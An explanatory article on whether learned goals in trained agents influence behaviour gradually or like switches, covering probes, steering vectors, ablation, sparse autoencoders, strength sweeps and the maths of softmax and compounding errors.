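# Whether learned goals in trained agents drive behaviour by degrees or as switches

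## What does it mean for a goal to act by degrees or as a switch?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action, until a task ends. Developers mostly train agents instead of writing their behaviour by hand. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the agent tries actions, a scoring rule rewards some of the results, and a training procedure adjusts numbers in the program to make the rewarded actions more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the program, so if the trained agent reliably heads for some kind of object, that tendency lies somewhere in those numbers, and researchers have begun to find parts of it.

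Some trained agents have internal signals that track a target and influence whether the agent pursues it. This influence is graded if a little more of the signal brings a little more pursuit, as with a dimmer. It is switch-like if behaviour changes abruptly at a threshold and hardly at all on either side of it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour from its internal signals. If the influence is graded, a reading of the signal gives an estimate of how hard the agent will try. If it is switch-like, the reading is mainly useful for showing which side of the threshold the signal is on and how close it is.

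### An agent at a fork

Suppose an agent in a maze reaches a fork where the left path leads to a ball and the right path leads elsewhere. A policy network controls the agent. This is a neural network that takes the current observation, here a picture of the maze, and outputs a probability for each available action, such as 70% for left and 30% for right. The network computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with every new picture, while the weights, which are the multipliers learned in training, stay fixed.

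Networks that process images arrange their activations in grids called channels. Each position in a channel corresponds to a place in the image, so a channel that responds to balls has high values where the ball is and low values elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze agent whose network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations about halfway through, or 32,768 activations in total. Channels can mark plans as well as objects. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Some of its channels are active on the squares from which the agent would move up, and others on the squares from which it would move down, left or right.

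### Having the information and using it

The claim that a network "represents its goal" may mean any of three things. The network may encode the target, so that an observer could work out from its activations where the ball is. The encoding may affect behaviour, so that changing it would change the network's actions. And the size of the encoding may determine the size of the effect.

A robot's network can encode a goal in activations that have little apparent effect on what the robot does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Twenty of 1,024 activation dimensions were enough to identify the goal. When the researchers overwrote those twenty with values from a different task, the robot mostly carried on with its original task, succeeding every time for three pairs of tasks and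 67% of the time for a fourth. Perhaps other parts of the network hold copies of the same information, or perhaps later parts don't use those twenty dimensions to select a goal.

A goal representation consists of internal activations that carry information about a target and causally affect whether the agent pursues it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) of research on the inner workings of networks, similarly defines a "feature" as something whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Philosophers also require that a representation be capable of being wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes this requirement, called misrepresentation, among the three tests it adopts from Harding (2023), alongside information and use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational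 Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a network that outputs a wrong label because it treats two different inputs as the same. The requirement also helps to explain the agent's behaviour at the fork. If an experimenter writes a high number into the ball channel at an empty dead end and the agent walks there, the mistake makes sense only because the channel stood for a ball.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use a stricter definition, in which a goal combines flexibly with knowledge about the world to produce rational behaviour. A habit, by contrast, may not be rational, and a desire may not affect behaviour at all. The classic test is devaluation. An experimenter moves the water in a rat's maze, and if the rat stops going to the old spot after only a little training, that is evidence of a goal. A ball channel could satisfy the looser definition and still feed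 a habit of turning towards round things. The distinction matters less to the question of degrees than one might expect, since habits also vary in strength.

Even if the ball channel passes every one of these tests, the claim about size is still open. A high number might reflect how sure the network is that a ball is there, how near the ball is, or how much it counts in the choice. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that an active concept is not yet a goal, since a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He also separates attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing ones, which it would hold in its weights. If training stored the ball's influence on the choice in the weights that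 read the ball channel, the channel could show the same number in an agent that crosses the whole maze for a ball and in one that ignores balls.

Researchers often assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network stores a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of that direction and adding up the products gives approximately the strength of the concept on the current input. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. Even where it holds, it describes how strongly a network represents a concept, so how strongly an agent pursues a goal must be measured separately.

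### What counts as strong pursuit

The easiest measure is the probability that the agent chooses the target, for example if it goes left at the fork in seventy of a hundred tries. A second is how long a detour the agent will take, or how much reward it will give up elsewhere, to reach the target. A third is persistence, meaning whether the agent keeps trying when a wall blocks the way or something pushes it back. These measures can give different results. For example, an agent might go for the ball every time when it is two steps away and never when it is twenty.

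*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model agent that had to reach a goal square on a grid. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, which suggests a faint pull, yet 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. On other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, one of them past a useless key, and there the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A pull that is usually too weak to cause a detour may show up plainly when following it adds no steps, although the two kinds of grid also differed in layout.

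Persistence can mislead as a measure of a goal because it also depends on skill. The same agent made fewer optimal moves as the grids grew and had more walls, and Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. An agent that never reaches a distant ball may not be inclined to go there or may be unable to find the way.

None of these measures supplies a natural unit of wanting. Chalmers notes that subjective probability has an absolute numerical scale, but degree of desire has no obvious one and arguably makes sense only relative to other options. Abel and Ho take an exact version of this point from von Neumann and Morgenstern's decision theory. If a utility function *u* captures an agent's preferences under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Doubling every utility, for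 example, changes no choice. An activation of 5 in one network therefore cannot be compared directly with an activation of 5 in another. The number gets its meaning from the choices it produces and from its natural range, which is the set of values the activation takes on ordinary inputs when no experimenter interferes.

### The shapes a response curve can take

A response curve plots how often or how strongly a behaviour occurs against the strength of an internal signal. Put the ball signal on the horizontal axis and the probability of going left on the vertical one. The curve might then be any of these:

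- A straight line. Each extra unit of signal adds the same amount, perhaps five percentage points. This can only hold over a limited stretch, because a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%. (Log-odds, the logarithm of one option's probability divided by its alternative's, have no such limits.)
- An S-shape. Little happens at first, then the probability climbs, then it levels off. The midpoint is the signal strength at which the curve reaches half of its full effect.
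- A step. The probability sits at one value below a threshold and at another value above it.
- A curve that saturates on one side. Saturation is the part of a curve where more signal no longer changes behaviour. If the ordinary signal already lies there, weakening it reduces pursuit and strengthening it does nothing.
- A rise and then a fall. Some extra signal increases pursuit, but a great deal of it drives the activations so far from anything in training that behaviour falls apart.
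- A label. Here the number tells later layers which target is at issue and has nothing to do with how much. Say that 2 stands for the ball and 4 for a bell. Turning the signal up from 2 to 4 sends the agent to the bell, and a plot of ball-seeking alone would show a peak at 2, easy to mistake for a rise and a fall in motivation.

An S-shape and a step differ only in steepness, and how steep a curve looks depends on the natural range of the signal. For example, an S-curve might climb from 10% to 90% as the signal goes from 3 to 4. If ordinary mazes produce signals scattered between 0 and 10, the agent almost always does one thing or the other, so it is reasonable to call this a switch. If ordinary mazes produce only signals between 3.2 and 3.8, the same curve is close to a straight line over that range.

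### Where a step can come from

An abrupt change in what the agent does can start at three places between the picture and the move.

Switch-like behaviour can start in the encoding. The ball channel may sit near 0 when the network detects no ball and near 1 when it detects one. Later layers might respond in proportion to the channel's value, but ordinary pictures wouldn't reveal this because they never produce intermediate values. An experimenter could find the graded response by setting the channel to 0.5 by hand.

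Switch-like behaviour can start in the layers that read the encoding. The signal might grow steadily as the agent gets nearer to the ball, while the later layers pass nothing on until the signal reaches a certain level or outweighs a rival signal favouring the right-hand path.

The step can also come from the final choice of action. Suppose the network's probability for "left" rises gradually from 45% to 55%. If the program always takes the most likely action, the move switches from right to left at 50%. If it draws actions at random according to their probabilities, the agent just goes left slightly more often, in 55% of tries instead of 45%. The selection rule causes the step in the first case, so a programmer could remove it without changing the network. Action probabilities are harder to interpret in agents that write out their reasoning before they act. Arghal and colleagues found that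 once their agent had finished reasoning, the probability of its action converged to 1. Because this would have made the agent look certain, they instead measured its uncertainty by counting how often it chose each move across repeated runs.

### Many pulls or one objective

Much of the interest in the question comes from shard theory, a research programme that Alex Turner and Quintin Pope started in 2022. On their account, reinforcement learning usually builds up a collection of shards, which are contextually activated influences on decisions, rather than an agent that pursues reward as such. In the standard example, a baby who tastes juice and likes the sugar acquires a juice-shard, which is active in situations like those where there was juice before and inactive in most others. When several shards are active together, each makes the agent more likely to choose particular plans. The forum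 page *Shard Theory* suggests that in large networks some shards could be sophisticated enough to model as players in a negotiation.

The language of bids suggests graded curves, because the more active the ball-shard is, the more its bid weighs against the others. The theory does not strictly imply this. A "contextually activated" shard could also be one that is fully on in a few situations and off in the rest, and a planner that simply accepted the highest bid would turn smooth bids into abrupt choices. Shard theory does not specify what form the bids take, how much weight each one has or how the planner combines them. The essay *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, which is sympathetic to the programme, argues that shard-based explanations are hard to prove wrong because there is no way to attach numbers to the theory's concepts. Fabien Roger doubts that a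 set of shards predicts anything that a single learned network for judging value would not. Both criticisms are fair to the theory as it stands, and measured response curves would supply some of the missing numbers.

The rival view is that the agent has one fixed objective. In the standard formalism of reinforcement learning, as Abel and Ho describe it, a reward function assigns a number to each experience, and the agent's goal is to maximise the expected total, usually with later rewards counting for less. An agent that did this perfectly would always choose the option with the larger expected total, however small the margin. At any one fork, then, the single-objective view predicts a switch. Suppose the ball is worth *v* points, the other path is worth 4 points, and each step towards the ball subtracts 1 point. If the ball is seven steps away, the agent goes left to the ball when *v* is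 above 11 and right when it is below.

The longest walk the same agent will accept for the ball is *v* − 4 steps, which rises in a straight line with *v*. In a batch of twelve mazes, with the ball one step away in the first, two in the second, and so on up to twelve, the number in which the agent goes left rises by one for each extra point of value between *v* = 4 and *v* = 16. A perfect maximiser thus produces a step on one measure and a steady climb on two others, so neither shape proves whether an agent has shards or a single objective.

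A better way to tell the views apart is to check whether the exchange rate stays the same across situations. An agent with one fixed objective that will walk six steps for a ball in one maze should walk six steps for it in any other, provided the alternatives are worth the same. If shards drive the agent, the rate should change with whatever activates them. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the target helped to predict whether their maze agent went for it, even after they allowed for the number of steps along the path. Straight-line distance should make no difference to a maximiser once path length is accounted for, so the result favours a pull that depends on context, although a maximiser that estimated path lengths badly might behave in much the same way.

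## How do researchers find a goal representation and vary its strength?

To draw a response curve for the agent at the fork, a researcher has to know which activations carry the ball signal and be able to vary its strength. Probes help locate the signal. Steering vectors, ablation, resampling and clamping can change its strength, but researchers mostly use them to show that a representation affects behaviour at all, which takes only one or two settings, fewer than a curve needs.

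### Reading a target with a probe

A linear probe is a simple model that predicts a fact about the situation from a network's activations. To train one for the ball, a researcher shows the network several thousand mazes, some with a ball and some without, and records the activations and the right answer for each. Training leaves the network unchanged and finds one weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high when there is a ball and low when there isn't.

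In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed an agent that plays Sokoban. Each layer of its network has 32 channels on an 8 by 8 grid that matches the board. For each square, the probe used the 32 activations at that position to predict whether the agent would later push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. With five possible answers, the probe had only 160 weights, which left it little room to overfit. The researchers also trained probes on the raw board to check whether the answer was easy to work out from the puzzle itself. Those probes did far worse, so the network had probably computed something about the agent's future moves.

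A probe can also estimate a quantity, such as the number of steps to the ball. Researchers often score it by R², the share of the variation in the true number that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect. A low score does not prove that the information is absent, because a linear probe can partly miss information encoded in a non-linear form. Arghal and colleagues found that their language model agent encodes a rough map of the grid in this form, including its own position and the goal's.

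High probe scores can also mislead. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), probes for distance in a large simulated maze scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on a learned representation of the goal, and just as well on the goal's raw coordinates and on a random scrambling of them. In a fixed maze, the goal's identity determines its distance from every location, so a flexible probe can learn the distances itself from any input that keeps the goals distinct.

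At best, a probe shows whether the goal's encoding is graded, which is the horizontal axis of the response curve. It doesn't show how behaviour, the vertical axis, changes with that encoding.

### Information that nothing uses

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that adds three numbers. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, its three middle activations are 5 (the first two inputs added), 9 (all three added) and 4 (the last input alone). The network outputs the 9 and doesn't use the other two activations. A probe on the first activation recovers the sum of the first two inputs perfectly, but changing that 5 to 500 would still leave the output at 9. Trained networks can also carry unused information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in controlled tests that probes extracted a property with high accuracy even when the task did not require it.

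Barez and colleagues add that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with its target. If balls appeared mostly in large mazes, for example, a "ball probe" might be detecting maze size instead. In their survey, they do not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network's internal parts produce its output.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) used one probe to measure a language model agent's tendency to take risks and another to measure its tendency to use tools such as web search. The probes had almost the same R², 0.795 and 0.792, but these scores did not predict how steering would affect the agent. Pushing the activations along the tool probe's direction made the agent use its tools more, while pushing them along the risk probe's direction only made it do less, at every strength.

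If the signal for the ball in an agent's activations rises smoothly as the agent gets closer, the signal could influence behaviour by degrees, trigger a switch in a later layer, or have no effect on behaviour. Researchers have to change the activations to find out which.

### Making a steering vector by subtraction

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. They usually compute it by recording the activations with the target present and again with it absent, then subtracting the second set from the first.

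Suppose a layer has just two activations. With a ball in the maze they are (1, 3), and in the same maze without the ball they are (0, 2). Subtracting gives the steering vector (1, 1). The researcher multiplies this vector by a number, the steering strength, and adds the result to the activations while the network is running. Suppose also that the later layers add the two activations together, subtract 3, and use the result as the log-odds of going left. Starting from the maze with no ball, the vector then has these effects:

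| Steering strength | Activations | Log-odds of left | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) | −3 | 5% |
| 0 | (0, 2) | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 2.5) | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | (1, 3) | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | (2, 4) | 3 | 95% |

At strength 1, the later layers receive exactly the input they would if there were a ball. At 0.5, they receive a halfway input that neither picture produces. The last column is a short, graded response curve.

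If the later layers used the difference between the two activations instead of their sum, the vector would have no effect at any strength, because the difference is −2 in every row, though a probe could still detect the ball perfectly.

In the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied, the target is a piece of cheese, and the vector covers every activation in one layer about halfway through the network. They recorded the activations with and without the cheese while the agent was on its starting square, then used the same vector at every square, so subtracting it is not quite the same as deleting the cheese from the picture. For example, if the cheese adds (1, 1) to the activations at the start but (2, 1) close up, subtracting (1, 1) there leaves (1, 0) behind.

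Researchers rarely have such a clean pair of inputs for a language model, so they average over many. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, generated 500 texts that express a concept and 500 that express its opposite or nothing in particular, averaged the activations of each set, and subtracted one average from the other. Averaging should cancel out accidental differences between texts, but some can remain in the vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made their vectors from multiple-choice questions and randomised whether A or B was the answer that showed the trait. Even so, models were often easier to steer towards one letter than the other.

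Researchers can also train a probe and use its weights as the steering vector. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) does this for the willingness to gamble.

### Removing, swapping and fixing activations

Ablation means setting activations to zero. The researcher zeroes the ball channel, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the agent's choices with its usual ones. This gives two points on the response curve, one at the ordinary signal and one at zero, so it can show that the channel matters but not how behaviour changes between those points. Zero also may not mean "no ball". The second activation in the example above is 2 when there is no ball, so zeroing it would make it lower than it is for either picture. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses a more selective version, removing the information about one property from a representation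 and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* concludes that a model did not need a property for its task if nothing changes after the property is removed. This conclusion is safe only if the removal was complete. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that tracked the cheese, so zeroing one leaves ten others that carry the same information. If performance drops, the property may still be unimportant, since the removal could have damaged something else.

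Resampling replaces activations with values from another input. The researcher runs the network on a second maze, copies the values of the ball channels, and pastes them in while the network processes the first maze. Mini and colleagues found that the agent's most likely move changed in 11% of cases when the second maze had the cheese in the same place, and in 40% when the cheese was elsewhere. This comparison separates the effect of the cheese's location from the effect of swapping in activations from another maze. Resampling could also trace part of a response curve if the researcher pasted in values from mazes where the signal is weak, middling and strong in turn. But if the network's ball signal is always near 0 or near 1, there are no middling values to use.

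Clamping fixes an activation at a chosen number, whatever the network computed for it. Mini and colleagues clamped a single activation to +5.5 to draw their agent towards a place with no cheese. Clamping has an advantage over adding when tracing a curve, because a given setting puts every maze at the same point on it. Adding 1 takes an activation from 0 to 1 in one maze and from 3 to 4 in another, while clamping can set both to 2. But clamping also erases any other information the activation was carrying.

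### What sparse autoencoders add

All of these methods need a researcher who already has a target in mind, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates. It is a second network, trained to represent the first network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, and then to rebuild the activations from those features. Since only a few features are active at once, each often corresponds to something a person can name. Fan and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features for one layer of a language model. Another language model had named each feature based on the text where it was active. They had agents choose between a safe payment and a gamble, and looked at which features were most active. They then steered the agents by adding to the values of the features related to risk and converting the result back into ordinary activations.

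Many autoencoders set weaker features to zero, which can make a gradual change look like a switch. Yap's autoencoder turned 2,048 activations into 16,384 possible features and kept only the 64 largest on each word or word fragment, setting the rest to zero. Suppose a feature's value before this cut rises through 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the cutoff is 0.95. The recorded values are then 0, 0, 1.0 and 1.1, which show a sudden jump even though the underlying activations changed smoothly.

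The cut also interferes with steering, since strengthening a feature that stays outside the top 64 has no effect. Yap avoided this by training the probes on the features, converting their weights back into a direction in the original activation space, and adding that direction to the activations. Researchers can scale the direction to any strength.

### Sweeping the strength

In a sweep, the researcher repeats the same situation at many steering strengths and records the behaviour each time. Tan and colleagues used seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the log-odds between two answers. They summarised each curve by the slope of the best-fitting straight line.

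Testing a steering vector at only one strength can be misleading. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares steering in ordinary chat with steering in an agent that uses tools. If the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat is below 1, the agent setting seems to weaken the vector, and if it is above 1, the setting seems to amplify it. For Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the agent setting seemed to weaken steering at one strength and amplify it at another.

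Pinto therefore requires at least five strengths, with the largest at least four times the smallest and some on each side of the midpoint. Only one of 25 sweeps in the data from Pinto's previous paper met this requirement. Five points will roughly locate the midpoint, but they may not show the shape of the curve. If the agent goes left 10% of the time at strength 2 and 90% at strength 3, the change could be a steep slope or a step, and researchers would need to test more strengths between 2 and 3 to find out which.

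### Controls for a sweep

A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a network does, so researchers also add random vectors of the same size at the same strengths for comparison. In the two-activation example, (1, −1) is as long as (1, 1) but carries no information about the ball. Pinto uses at least five random vectors for each steering vector. The difference between agent and chat must be larger for the steering vector than for the random ones, and Pinto excludes from the conclusions any case whose midpoint lies beyond the strength at which this stops being true.

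The agent also has to remain competent. If it wanders into walls at high strength, its failure to reach the ball is weak evidence of how strongly the ball attracts it. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) adjusted a single neuron to make a language model's replies more distant. The replies generally grew more distant up to a strength of 0.4, but at 0.5 they became vaguer instead. The model was starting to break down at that point, but a curve showing only how distant the replies were would seem to saturate.

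Discarding the broken responses doesn't fully solve the problem. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) used steering to induce states such as gratitude in simulated survey respondents, and only 72% to 77% of answers were usable at the highest strength. The last point on each curve therefore describes only the usable answers, which may not be typical. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a separate measure, cross-entropy, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. They computed it on a million words and word fragments.

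Pinto's data include an example of what happens without such a check. In one model, the steered behaviour rose almost to its maximum at strength 30, then fell to about zero at 43 because the outputs had collapsed. The standard curve fit treated that fall as the response and put the midpoint at 37, which made the vector look much weaker in the agent than in chat. Measured by where the response first crossed one half, the vector looked slightly stronger in the agent. Pinto excluded the case.

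The remaining control is to compare the sweep with the signal's natural range. Before sweeping, the researcher records the signal on many ordinary inputs and marks those values on the horizontal axis. Suppose the agent's ball-seeking rises steeply as the signal goes from 3 to 6, but in ordinary mazes the signal never exceeds 1. The steep rise then happens only when the researcher raises the signal artificially, so it doesn't describe how the agent behaves in ordinary mazes.

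A model can behave competently even when a signal is unnatural. At strength 3, Yap's tool-use vector was 12.8 times as large as the model's typical activations, but the model's output was still coherent in 74% of scenarios. A signal can also be unnatural when each activation stays within its own range. In the two-activation case, clamping the first activation to 0 while the second is 3 gives (0, 3). Each of these values occurs in one of the two pictures, but neither picture produces both.

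Natural units also make it easier to compare agents. The strongest setting in Pinto's sweeps was 13 for one model and 4,096 for another, so comparing the raw numbers reveals little. A strength of twice the usual difference between a maze with a ball and a maze without one means much the same thing in any network.

### The averaging trap

Suppose a researcher steers an agent at 100 different forks, and at each one the agent's choice switches abruptly from right to left as the steering gets stronger. The first switch happens at strength 0.01, the second at 0.02, and so on up to 1. At strength 0.3, the agent goes left at 30 of the forks. Plotted against strength, the share of left turns is a nearly straight line from 0 to 100%, although the agent doesn't respond by degrees at any single fork.

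Now suppose that all the forks are alike and the probability of going left equals the strength. At 0.3, one run at each fork again gives about 30 left turns. Ten runs at each fork would distinguish the two cases. If the forks are switches, 30 of them give ten left turns each and the other 70 give none, whereas if the influence is graded, more than 90 of the forks give between one and five.

Researchers in other fields know that a gradual average can hide sudden individual changes. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites the psychologist Estes's warning that an average learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual ones. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, their average performance improves gradually. *Ciona Brachyury proximal and distal enhancers have different FGF dose-response relationships*, a study of sea squirt embryos, describes two ways a gene's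 total activity can fall gradually under a drug. Cells may turn the gene off one by one, which the paper calls a "switch", or its activity may fall in all of them together, which it calls a "fade". The researchers had to measure individual cells to find out which was happening.

If more signal never reduces ball-seeking at any fork, a gradual average may still hide switches, but a sudden jump in the average means that at least some forks jumped at that strength. This condition often fails for language models. Tan and colleagues found that for several traits, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a share of 3% to 50%, depending on the dataset. Opposite changes can cancel out, so the average stays flat if the agent swings left at 50 forks and right at 50 others.

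An average can also be unlike most of the model's responses. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers adjusted the steering until responses scored 30 out of 100 on average, but most individual responses were either largely on topic or completely derailed.

Few published designs can show whether a goal acts by degrees or as a switch in a single situation. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports the share of 100 examples in which steering reverses a model's decision about whether to use a tool, and Pinto pools yes-or-no outcomes over about 200 items. Either result could come from many separate switches. Fan and colleagues report the percentage of 40 agents that take a gamble. All 40 face the same choice, so the result is closer to a curve for a single situation, but the curve plots gambling against prize size, with separate lines for only a few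 steering strengths.

Tan and colleagues calculated a slope for every question, which is how they discovered the reversals. A slope alone can't distinguish a steady climb from a step in the middle of the range, because both can have the same slope. Taimeskhanov and colleagues plot how the probabilities of individual next words change with steering strength in one fixed context, which is the kind of curve needed to tell them apart. But their curves for whether a whole text expresses a concept are averages over 12 prompts with 32 texts each.

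Mini and colleagues plotted the probability that their maze agent would head for the cheese at each of 100 forks, before and after subtracting the cheese vector. This gives only two points on each fork's curve of probability against vector strength. Measuring all 100 curves at 21 strengths would take 2,100 passes through a fairly small network. No runs would need repeating, because the network outputs its probabilities directly.

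## How can a smooth internal change produce a sudden change in behaviour?

If a researcher raises the ball signal in even steps at a single fork, the agent's behaviour may change unevenly. The network's last operation converts scores into probabilities, which is enough to turn a linear change in scores into an S-shaped change in probabilities. The rule for picking an action, the number of choices in the task and the path the researcher takes through the activations can each make the change more abrupt.

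### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a policy network gives each action a score called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. With two actions whose logits are L and R, this gives

P(left) = e^L / (e^L + e^R).

Dividing P(left) by P(right) cancels the total and leaves e^(L − R), so the log-odds of going left are simply L − R. Suppose a signal *s* adds to that difference in proportion to its strength. The log-odds are then *a·s* + *b*, where *a* is the amount that each unit of signal adds and *b* is the value with no signal. To get back to a probability, apply the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

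P(left) = σ(*a·s* + *b*).

With *a* = 2 and *b* = −3, the results are:

| Signal | Log-odds of left | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 0.998 |

Raising the signal from 1.5 to 2.5 adds 38 percentage points to the probability of going left, while raising it from 3.5 to 4.5 adds less than two. Yet the signal has the same influence in both ranges, since each unit multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. Between 3.5 and 4.5 the odds rise from 55 to 1 to about 400 to 1, but the probability barely changes because it is already close to 1. A researcher who can read the network's probabilities should therefore plot log-odds as well. A straight line on that plot means the influence is graded, even where the probability looks saturated.

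The number *a* sets how abrupt the curve looks. Where the probability is *p*, the slope is *a·p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at the midpoint, *s* = −*b*/*a* (1.5 here). The probability climbs from 10% to 90% over 4.4/*a* units of signal, which is 2.2 units when *a* is 2 and 0.22 when *a* is 20. If the signal naturally varies over a wide range, the curve for *a* = 20 looks like a switch, even though no part of the network contains a threshold.

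### Taking the likeliest action

Greedy choice, which means always taking the most probable action, turns this curve into a step. In the example, the agent always goes left when the signal is above 1.5 and never when it is below.

Programs that run language models usually also offer settings between greedy choice and ordinary random sampling. The user chooses a temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 0.1 makes *a* and *b* ten times as large. As the signal goes from 1.4 to 1.6, the probability of going left rises from 12% to 88%, whereas at a temperature of 1 it rises only from 45% to 55%. Greedy choice is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. Two researchers who test the same network at different temperatures will therefore measure different slopes, and they have to correct for this before they compare results.

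### Many choices in a row

Suppose the ball lies beyond twenty forks and a single wrong turn ends the run. If the agent turns the right way with probability 0.9 at each fork, it reaches the ball in 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of runs. At 0.99 per fork, it succeeds in 82%. On the curve above, the probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99 as the signal rises from about 2.6 to 3.8. A plot of completed runs is steepest over this range, even though a plot of single choices is nearly flat there.

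*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that if each step succeeds with probability *p*, all *t* steps succeed with probability *p*^*t*, which falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is about 7 steps when *p* is 0.9, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999.

Adding forks shifts the curve along the signal axis more than it steepens it. The midpoint is about 3.2 for the twenty-fork task, compared with 1.5 for a single fork, while the stretch from 10% to 90% shrinks only from 2.2 units to 1.6. More forks push the midpoint higher but never narrow that stretch below about 1.5. A researcher who counted only completed runs could easily miss the lower part of the response, because at a signal of 2.5 the agent picks the right path 88% of the time but finishes only 8% of its runs.

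The rule *p*^*t* applies only if the agent cannot repair a mistake. Suppose it could reverse half of its wrong turns in time. It would then complete a run of twenty forks 36% of the time if it chose correctly at each fork with probability 0.9, and 90% of the time if that probability were 0.99. If it could reverse nine in ten, the figures would be 82% and 98%. Better recovery therefore reduces the effect that a small change in each choice has on the whole run.

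An agent can recover from a mistake only if it can undo the mistake, there is some sign of it, and the agent acts on that sign. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs of language model agents doing software, computer and science tasks. After a first mistake, the agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Software agents often failed to notice their errors but recovered anyway because the environment gave them plenty of feedback. Agents operating a computer noticed their errors more often but stayed stuck. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked at 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record held evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Failed runs can't show how often such teams recover, but these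 show that feedback alone isn't enough.

The rule also assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors cause further errors by having models keep a running sum and planting wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, except for models that reasoned before answering.

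When errors cluster like this, *p*^*t* can be far too low if *p* is an average. Imagine an agent that makes no mistakes in half of its runs and has a one-in-five chance of getting each step wrong in the other half. Its average accuracy is 0.9, which would predict that 12% of twenty-step runs are perfect, but 51% are.

Being able to undo mistakes doesn't always smooth the curve, either. Suppose an agent starts in a corridor, ten steps from a ball at one end and ten steps from an exit at the other. It steps towards the ball with probability *p* and towards the exit otherwise, until it reaches one of them. Although it can undo any step along the way, the log-odds of reaching the ball first are ten times the log-odds of a single step towards it. As *p* goes from 0.45 to 0.55, the chance of ending at the ball goes from 12% to 88%. This is the same curve that a temperature of 0.1 produced at the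 fork. An agent that clearly favours the ball is almost certain to reach it despite some wrong steps, but when the agent is nearly indifferent, a small change in *p* greatly changes its chance of getting there.

### Steering and examples on one scale

The formula *a·s* + *b* is only useful if real networks follow something like it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. The researchers gave a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 statements for each of five personas (psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning) and asked whether it would say each one. Someone with the persona would answer "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half. The researchers measured the probability that the model gave the answer matching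 the persona.

The researchers pushed the model towards each persona in two ways. They put up to 128 example questions in the prompt, each with the persona's answer, and they added a steering vector for the persona at one layer. They combined 25 different numbers of examples with 29 steering strengths, giving 725 combinations for each persona.

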